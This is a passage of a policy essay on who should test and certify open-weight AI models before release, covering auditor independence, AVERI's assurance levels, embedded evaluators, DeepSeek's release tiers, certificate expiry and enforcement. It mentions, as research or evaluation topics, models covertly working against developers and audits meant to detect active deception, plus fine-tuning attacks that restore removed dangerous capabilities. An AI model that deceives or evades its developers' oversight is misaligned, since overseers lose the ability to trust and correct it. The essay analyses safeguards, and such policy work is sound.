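Private auditors can pay salaries that governments usually cannot, and several firms can work at once. However, the company they examine usually chooses and pays them, and companies may not hire an auditor known for failing the models it tests.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested how much this matters. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy.

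Under the ordinary system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than a model's hidden capabilities. Still, this is unusually direct evidence that the same kind of auditors behave differently when the firm they audit no longer chooses and pays them.

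If developers can choose their certifier, they can shop for a lenient one. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as makers of a hip implant modelled on ones that had already been recalled, and found European certifiers willing to approve it. Manufacturers could apply to any of dozens of these bodies, and approval from one let them sell across the European market. The EU tightened its requirements for certifiers in 2017. Fewer bodies then qualified, and in 2023 the EU had to extend its deadlines, partly because the certifiers could not review existing devices fast enough. AI regulators could face the same trade-off between strict accreditation and fast reviews.

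Some auditors want stricter rules for their own profession. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors hired under the White House accord. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments, so it would probably gain from such rules. But the point about undercutting is sound, because a proper attack test costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and a developer that wants only a certificate has a strong incentive to buy a cheaper test.

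### AVERI's proposals

The most detailed plan for private auditing comes from AVERI, a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
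| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of the model, with some filters switched off, and a few internal documents | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some model internals, training logs and data, plus staff interviews and the model without safeguards | A near-term goal for leading companies |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full model internals, with authority to examine any concern | No |
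| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Enough of the company's systems, hardware and management to detect active deception | No |

AAL-1 is too weak for an absence standard because it lets testers query a model but not fine-tune it. Testers would get the full access they need at AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues consider impractical for now. But they are describing audits of whole companies, including unreleased models and internal decisions. Testing a single set of weights that the developer is about to publish anyway is much easier, so testers could have AAL-3 access to the model before the rest of AAL-3 becomes practical.

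Checking how the developer trained the model is harder. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits at the two lower levels may catch honest errors but are less likely to catch fraud. A certificate that relied on the developer's account of its data filter would have the same weakness. This is a good reason to rely mainly on attacks against the weights.

One argument for auditing the whole company is that an auditor can assess one model correctly and miss a more dangerous one. A certificate for open weights can avoid much of this problem by covering only the exact files the testers attacked. The developer would need another certificate to publish a version with extra training in biology or programming.

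To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties and use standard contracts that make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. Anyone moving between an auditor and a developer would have to wait for a set period. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. An accreditation programme would certify auditors at several levels and in particular specialisms. Certifying by specialism suits this kind of testing because an expert in network attacks may know nothing about virology.

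The proposal would also create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw auditors' accreditation, with the government approving its standards. The nonprofit would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The board inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies. In 2023 its staff found that in about 46% of the audits they inspected, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Still, the finding suggests that accreditation alone does not guarantee careful work and that someone has to keep checking the audits.

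AVERI has its own possible conflicts of interest. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, its funders include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI developers. Several people who contributed to the paper work for organisations that test or certify products. People who expect to do the auditing should not be the only ones designing the system, but these ties don't discredit the proposals, which would require such ties to be disclosed.

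### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Developers have recently begun inviting evaluators to work inside their laboratories. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the work, the firms can see source code, intermediate versions of models, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers.

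With such access, an evaluator could record which data the developer uses and watch the developer apply the filter during training. Outsiders who arrive just before release have to reconstruct this from logs.

However, none of the evaluators is currently assigned to find out whether an attacker could restore a missing capability. Apollo will study whether models might covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

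OpenAI chose the evaluators and agreed the terms with them. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit such evaluators' access or stop using them. The US nuclear regulator also keeps inspectors at power plants, but it employs them itself and normally moves them within seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff. Embedded AI evaluators would be more useful to a certifier if a similar regulator employed them and limited their postings in the same way. Even without these changes, they could witness the training, provided they had no part in the verdict.

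### Too few testers

The same few organisations repeatedly test models or review the tests. METR reviewed the gpt-oss tests, Apollo evaluated GPT-5 and Inkling, and both now have agreements to work inside OpenAI. A strict rule against recent ties with developers would disqualify some of the most experienced testers. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) also raises the problem of finding enough qualified auditors.

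Paskov and colleagues counted 37 open-weight model families released in the 16 months to April 2026, or about 28 a year. If every family needed a two-month test by two separate teams, about nine teams would have to work all year. Computing for the four attacks described earlier would cost $400,000 per model under a $100,000 standard, or about $11 million for 28 models, excluding staff pay. That is more than the American centre's annual budget, although it is a small sum for the AI industry.

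Most of those families would probably not need the full test. A cheap first check could clear models that are obviously too weak to be dangerous, so the skilled teams could focus on the rest. The check should depend on the model's capabilities, not the company's size, because a small company can fine-tune a powerful model that someone else published.

### An international body

Anyone in the world can download weights published in one country, so a national certificate protects a country only from its own developers. An international body could also stop developers from moving to the country with the easiest test. Amodei, who wants China to take part in testing, suggested in his July post for Anthropic that limited cooperation against biological weapons might be possible because it would be in China's interest too.

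International agreement looks politically difficult for now. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called in September for a single set of global principles, and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. Even willing governments would hesitate to give foreign inspectors their secret test questions or their leading companies' unreleased weights. The International Atomic Energy Agency can count and seal nuclear material, but weights are files that anyone can copy without leaving a trace.

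A more modest arrangement would let each country run its own tests and recognise certificates from others that use the same method, much as countries do under Common Criteria. Developers would not have to repeat the test in every market, but they could shop for the most lenient country unless countries could inspect one another's testers and reject certificates they did not trust.

### Mandatory testing, or a "DMV for AI"

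Amodei wants testing to be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, but his July post does not specify who should run the tests or act on the results. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects to any regulatory agency for AI, which he calls a "DMV for AI" after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He predicts that it would cause long queues and put the US at a disadvantage to China, which he thinks will not adopt the same constraints. He also accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that it can easily afford but its smaller rivals cannot.

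Amodei replied that the effect depends on what the regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the largest companies and favour smaller ones, for example by exempting developers with low revenue or training costs. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules, and that China already has stricter rules on labelling AI-generated content than the United States. The restaurant comparison answers the claim that regulation destroys competition, but not the claim about queues, which seem likely at first because there are so few qualified testers.

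Sacks's better argument is that AI is "too powerful to centralize". An office that can refuse a certificate can punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety. Amodei's exemptions would not prevent this, because the office could still do it to the large companies. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make such misuse harder.

A third position is to keep the requirement but have private organisations do the work. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would define the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. California's SB 813 draws on similar ideas, offering legal protection in return for certification.

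For this to work, the government has to notice when a private regulator is failing. For common problems, it could count complaints or accidents. But catastrophic misuse is rare, so a lenient certifier could have a perfect record for years and attract most of the customers. Under SB 813, the developers it certified would also be harder to sue. Competition could still help develop new attacks, because the government can measure which team recovers the most capability from a control model.

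### One workable division

The table compares how well each candidate could do each job.

| Candidate | Set the acceptable risk | Write the method | Run the test | Issue the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Poor; others bear the harm | Useful advice | Useful first round | Poor; they profit from a pass |
| Industry bodies | Poor | Good at proposing attacks | Can help to fund it | Poor; members judge one another |
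| Government institutes | Can advise elected politicians | Good | Best for classified or hazardous work | Risky if they also ran the test |
| Licensed private auditors | Poor; no public mandate | Useful advice | Good if someone else assigns and pays them | Open to shopping |
| International body | Not realistic soon | Good for a common method | Lacks access and staff | Could help countries recognise certificates |

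Based on this comparison, the following division seems the most workable, though no country has tried it for AI.

1. Elected politicians set the acceptable risk in a public rule that specifies the harm, the threshold and the attack budget. They take expert advice, and publish their reasons.
2. A government technical institute writes the method and keeps the secret tasks. Developers, academics and foreign institutes can propose attacks, but no developer has a vote.
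3. Two licensed teams from different organisations run the test. The regulator assigns them and pays them from a levy on developers, and the institute repeats a random sample of their work. Government laboratories handle the most hazardous biology.
4. A small regulator, separate from the institute, issues or refuses the certificate. It publishes the verdict with reasons, and a developer can appeal to a court.

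Assigning and paying testers independently of developers follows the approach that worked in Gujarat, and it prevents developers from shopping for a lenient tester. Private teams supply skilled people whom a government might struggle to hire. Keeping the regulator separate from the institute means that the people who decide are not defending their own test. This division of roles also answers part of Sacks's objection, since no single office would control both the threshold and the verdict.

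The weakest point is political control of the regulator. A government could appoint a loyal head, leave the post empty, cut the budget or stop the regulator from publishing. The American centre has recently gone without a permanent head and stopped publishing its research. A law can fix the head's term and require publication, but a determined government may evade both. Licensed testers should therefore have their own right to publish their scores, and at least one foreign institute should receive the weights before release. As the British dispute showed, the same government might also be able to block the foreign institute's check.

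## Deciding on release and living with the decision

A verdict under an absence standard determines whether a developer may publish one set of weights. A developer whose model fails can still offer it in other ways, and people can keep attacking a model that passed for as long as anyone has a copy.

### What each verdict allows

The developer may publish the tested files only if the model passes on every capability in the standard. If the model passes on biology but fails on cybersecurity, the developer keeps the weights private, because anyone who downloaded them would get its cybersecurity capabilities too.

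If a model fails the test, the developer can build a version without the capability, offer the model as a hosted service, or keep it private. Building a new version is hard because unlearning applied to the finished model would probably not survive the attack test. The developer would need a new pretraining run with a better filter, unless it had trained the capability into a removable module from the start. Either way, the result is a different model and needs its own test. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, much as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Under an absence standard, a reduction like this would help only if the new version stayed below the threshold after attack.

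A developer who offers hosted access to a model with a dangerous capability has to show that filters, monitoring and account bans stop people from misusing that capability, and that nobody can steal the weights. If those safeguards are too weak for the harm at stake, the developer should not release the model in any form.

After an inconclusive result, the developer can run more tests on the same model and apply again. A model that has failed can normally be published only if the threshold or the attack budget is changed by the authority that set it.

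DeepSeek, one of the main Chinese developers of open-weight models, adopted its own release rule in December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describe the rule's three tiers. DeepSeek assigns a tier separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, because a model that is unremarkable on average could still lead in one of these areas.

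| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against the company's "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | The same approval, plus a documented safety margin below the red lines |

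DeepSeek approves hosted access and the release of weights separately, so it can offer a model online without releasing its weights. Inc. Russia reports that if DeepSeek cannot show a margin at L3, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular capabilities.

The boundaries between the tiers are relative thresholds, so they rise whenever another developer publishes a stronger model. Only the red lines could work as an absolute limit, and DeepSeek bases them on expert judgment without fixed numbers. DeepSeek has not promised to publish its margin analyses. The committee has at least seven members, who come from the company's own management, safety, legal, product and other teams (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). DeepSeek also tests every candidate without the filters that run on its servers. That is a sensible minimum, but a much weaker test than training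 the model for the dangerous capability. The policy is still a real improvement over deciding on release with no stated conditions.

### Widening access in stages

A developer does not have to move from private testing to publication in one step. Thinking Machines proposes to choose, at each point, the most open form of access that the evidence supports:

1. A limited group, starting with defenders, can send requests to the model. They use the time to find weaknesses in their own systems and repair them.
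2. The public gets monitored access, which shows the developer how people try to misuse the model.
3. Customers can fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. Vetted defenders can use this to build tools that detect and block attacks.
4. The developer publishes the weights.

The company also wants to let vetted safety researchers examine a model's internals before publication. In its view, a model need not pass through every stage to open weights. It could stay at the second stage indefinitely, or a model held back today could become safe to publish once defences improve.

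The developer can reverse the first three steps by withdrawing access, but it cannot reverse the fourth, publishing the weights. The earlier steps provide limited evidence about whether publication is safe. Someone planning a serious attack has good reason to avoid a monitored service and wait for the weights, so a year of hosted access without serious misuse would not show that publication was safe. Hosted access is more useful for giving defenders time to prepare.

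An absence standard would settle some of the questions that Thinking Machines leaves open, at least for the final step. The model would have to pass, any remaining doubt would block publication, and a working attack would be an obvious reason to pause.

The company also leaves open the harder question of how to measure whether the outside world is ready. For cybersecurity, one could measure how many important systems have installed the fixes that defenders developed during early access. But a standard with a fixed threshold would not reflect that measurement unless politicians revised the threshold as defences improved. Such revisions would make sense in principle, but a developer eager to release a model would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the improvement.

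### Why a certificate can stop being true

A published model's weights do not change, but what an attacker can do with a given budget does. Cheaper computing is the simplest case. Suppose the cheapest attack that restores a capability costs C, the standard assumes a budget of B, and the cost of the attack halves every h months. The attack comes within the budget after

h × log₂(C/B) months.

If C is $250,000, B is $100,000 and the cost halves every year, the certificate is true for about 16 months. If C is $1 million, it is true for about 40 months. These figures are invented, but they show that even with a recovery cost ten times the budget, the certificate lasts only a few years. A standard that set the budget as a number of arithmetic operations would keep the certificate formally true, but attackers could still afford more operations each year.

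Newly published data can make an attack cheaper. In the earlier example of a successful $100,000 attack, $60,000 went to specialists who wrote training examples. If someone posted similar examples online, the same attack would cost $40,000. New tools can also help attackers by letting a model keep track of longer tasks or recover from its mistakes. An attacker can also train the published model on the outputs of stronger models that come out later.

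A better attack method differs slightly in that it shows the certificate was wrong from the start, since the definition of absence already covers future methods. The effect is the same for anyone who relied on the certificate.

### What expiry and review can achieve

An expiry date on a certificate can commit the regulator to checking the model again, for example after a year, with the newest attacks and current prices. It cannot remove copies already on people's computers. The regulator should also review a certificate early if someone reports a working attack or publishes important data. Retesting every certified model each year would soon take up most of the qualified testers' time, so the strongest and most widely used models should come first.

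If a model fails its review, the regulator can raise the attack budget or add the new attack to the test for later models. It should also stop developers from relying on the old certificate when they publish modified versions of the failed model.

The regulator can warn the people who would have to deal with an attack. After a biological finding, these might include companies that make DNA to order, and after a cyber finding, the makers of vulnerable software. Publicly announcing that a popular model's dangerous capabilities can now be restored with few resources would also alert attackers. The regulator could therefore warn defenders privately first, as security researchers do when they give a software company time to fix a flaw before publishing it.

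Websites and cloud companies could be required to stop offering the model. This would make it less convenient to obtain and could slow its spread, but anyone who already had the weights could keep using them. Most of the benefit of a review therefore comes from the time it gives defenders.

### How long the defenders have

Defenders may have little time to prepare for open-weight models with dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It calls this gap "preparation time", because defenders with access to the best closed models can use it to prepare before the same capabilities become available without safeguards.

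The estimate matches each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well. UK AISI measured performance on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks, including The Last Ones.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with the best closed models of 4 months earlier | Level with a closed model released just under 7 months earlier |
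| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with a closed model released 5 months earlier | Worse than a closed model released 7 months earlier |

DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones suggests a longer lag than the headline range, especially since the closed model that beat it was not a leader in cybersecurity at its own release. But UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later put the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3. The two estimates use different tests, so they do not show that the gap has widened.

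UK AISI warns that its figure does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that closed models made in the spring of 2026. Closed models have improved again since then. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with much stronger protections than The Last Ones and no planted route for the attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, at median costs of $429 and $168 respectively. The models' safeguards were off, and a configuration mistake gave them a better starting position than intended. The test also had no human defenders, so the result does not show that the models could defeat a well-run security team.

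OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models still lag by four to seven months, one could match it between January and April 2027. That model might also be cheaper to run. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that Vals, a testing company, had models try to break into two simulated company networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives at $2 to $3 per attempt, while a restricted OpenAI model completed 81% at $17 to $46.

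Defenders can make some progress in a few months. Anthropic gave 13 large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to a paper summary published by Mediafax, they disclosed about 120% more software flaws when compared with 267 Chinese technology companies without access, but only about 40% more when compared with 26 large companies outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 companies, so early access may not explain the whole difference. Disclosing a flaw also does not repair it on every affected computer, though software companies can distribute a repair in days. A few months would help much less in biology, where defences take longer to build.

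### Whether defenders lose more than attackers

The International Center for Law & Economics, like the signatories of the July open letter, defends open models partly on security grounds. It wants a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. The head of Vals points out that low prices also help, because small companies can afford to test their own networks.

The usual reply is to give vetted defenders hosted access. This would have helped Hugging Face investigate the July attack if the company already had access to a closed model without refusals. But vetting takes time, and far more organisations need defending than any developer could vet. Some cannot send sensitive data to another company, and all would depend on a provider that could raise its prices or cut them off.

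Attackers also benefit from open weights. Ding and Anderson report that CrowdStrike, a security company, found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Nobody has reliably measured whether attackers or defenders gain more, and the answer probably depends on how quickly organisations install security patches.

This objection is strongest in cybersecurity, because offensive and defensive skills are hard to separate. A high threshold, such as taking over a well-defended network without human help, would hinder defenders less than one that excluded every model able to find serious flaws. For capabilities below the high threshold, a delay between hosted access and publication seems more proportionate than a permanent ban.

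### Whether the standard favours large closed companies

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that strict rules put open developers at a disadvantage because closed developers, who control how people use their models, can comply more easily. It predicts an economy in which everyone rents capable AI from a few companies. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* also argues that government restrictions are a greater risk than open models.

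The cost of testing is the easier part of this problem to solve because the levy that pays the testers could rise with a developer's revenue. AI Frontiers itself accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluation and a documented release decision.

Open developers face a larger disadvantage when a model fails. A closed developer can add monitoring and keep selling its model, but an open developer has to withhold the weights or pay for another pretraining run, which a small company may not be able to afford. The open developer could earn back some of the money by licensing the model to a cloud company that would host and monitor it, but users could not run or modify the model themselves.

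Closed companies can withdraw a model and open developers cannot, so even a better-drafted standard would favour closed companies whenever a model had a dangerous capability. Keeping the list of dangerous capabilities short would limit the damage to competition, as would publishing the criteria so that a small company could design its training data to meet them.

### Whether information adds much to biological risk

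Michael Frank, a visiting fellow at the Wilson Center, argues in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* that the hard limits on biological misuse lie outside the text a model can produce. He lists hands-on expertise, laboratories, materials, equipment, checks on purchases and DNA orders, and detection. He would strengthen those controls directly and leave open models unrestricted. The laboratory trial with novices partly supports this view, although the models it used are now old.

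Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* adds that most bioterrorists are very bad at carrying out attacks, and that the median number of deaths in the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. AI would presumably make attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so governments would see a small attack and react before a large one. The essay acknowledges the argument's main weakness: attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast that a large attack might come without a small one first.

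Waiting for a warning before restricting a model is also a much weaker strategy when the weights are open. A government that bans the model after the first attack cannot take back the copies, so the ban cannot undo the mistake of releasing it.

Frank's list also includes hands-on expertise, which models may be able to supply. Part of that expertise is knowing why an experiment failed, which the troubleshooting tests measure. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models often showed more biological expertise than human experts.

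Frank is right that closed models can provide much of the same text, but their developers can also notice a suspicious pattern of questions and ban the user. His case for stronger controls on DNA orders and equipment is sound and compatible with an absence standard. The best way to meet his objection is to set the biological threshold at substantial practical help with agents that could cause a pandemic, not at textbook knowledge. Filtering seems to remove specialist biology with little harm to other abilities, so such a standard might also exclude fewer useful models than one for cybersecurity.

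### Whether foreign developers would ignore it

At least seven Chinese developers release highly capable open-weight models, according to *Red Lines* (2026). If they ignored the standard, attackers could download their models even while American and European developers withheld their own. Just Security warns that shutting down open-weight development in the United States would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

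Chinese developers' record on testing supports the objection. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

Chinese developers' recent behaviour is more encouraging. Besides the changes at DeepSeek, Tencent and Moonshot, Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, and Z.AI warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3. Ding and Anderson report that China's commerce ministry has also drafted an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and that the ban could restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models.

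China may be acting mainly to keep a strategic asset. An analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson says that Beijing increasingly sees cyber capabilities as one. This motive would matter little to a potential victim abroad if the weights stayed private, but it means that China's restrictions may not extend to other dangers. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in a July speech, and argues that the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

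Foreign developers will not necessarily ignore every restriction, but their cooperation is voluntary or depends on a government that could reverse its policy. A single capable developer outside the system could make a dangerous model available everywhere. A national standard can delay that outcome by reducing the number of developers who might cause it.

### What governments can do about uncertified models

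Governments have the most power before publication, when one company holds the weights and export controls can be very effective. In June 2026, an export control order required a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). This was a blunt measure even for a hosted service, and no company can switch off published weights in the same way.

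Export controls on open models also have a drawback that the Anthropic case does not show. According to another article in Just Security, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who obtained the weights, which would end open access, and the controls would do little about domestic misuse.

After a model is published, governments can pressure the companies that distribute or run it. MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail a safety assessment and enforce the ban through sites such as Hugging Face and cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. American officials have discussed sanctions over Chinese models, and Lawfare describes a push to make companies liable for hosting them.

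A hosting site can use hashes to find and remove exact copies of a banned model, but not modified ones, and people modify popular models constantly. AI Frontiers counted more than 160,000 shared derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen in 2025. A site would need to test a model's ancestry to find disguised copies, and it would still have no control over files people exchange privately.

Cloud rules would work best against the largest models, which most people could run only on rented hardware. A model that runs on a laptop needs no cloud provider. Providers may also be unable to tell which model a customer has loaded onto rented chips unless the law lets them inspect it.

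Critics of such bans say that only law-abiding companies would obey them. MacCarthy replies that governments also ban guns and child sexual abuse material, even though some people break the law, and that a ban would make dangerous models unattractive to ordinary users. This argument is good where harm depends on how many people use a model. It is weaker for a pandemic, which one determined group might cause with a single copy. But a ban would also deprive the developer of legitimate customers, which would remove much of the commercial reason to publish an uncertified model.

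American law cannot easily reach servers and developers abroad. MacCarthy therefore wants the United States to cooperate with China on narrow technical risks, and to require both foreign and domestic models to meet American safety rules before they enter the American market. To use market access as leverage over developers of open-weight models, the government would first have to end any exemption for those models.
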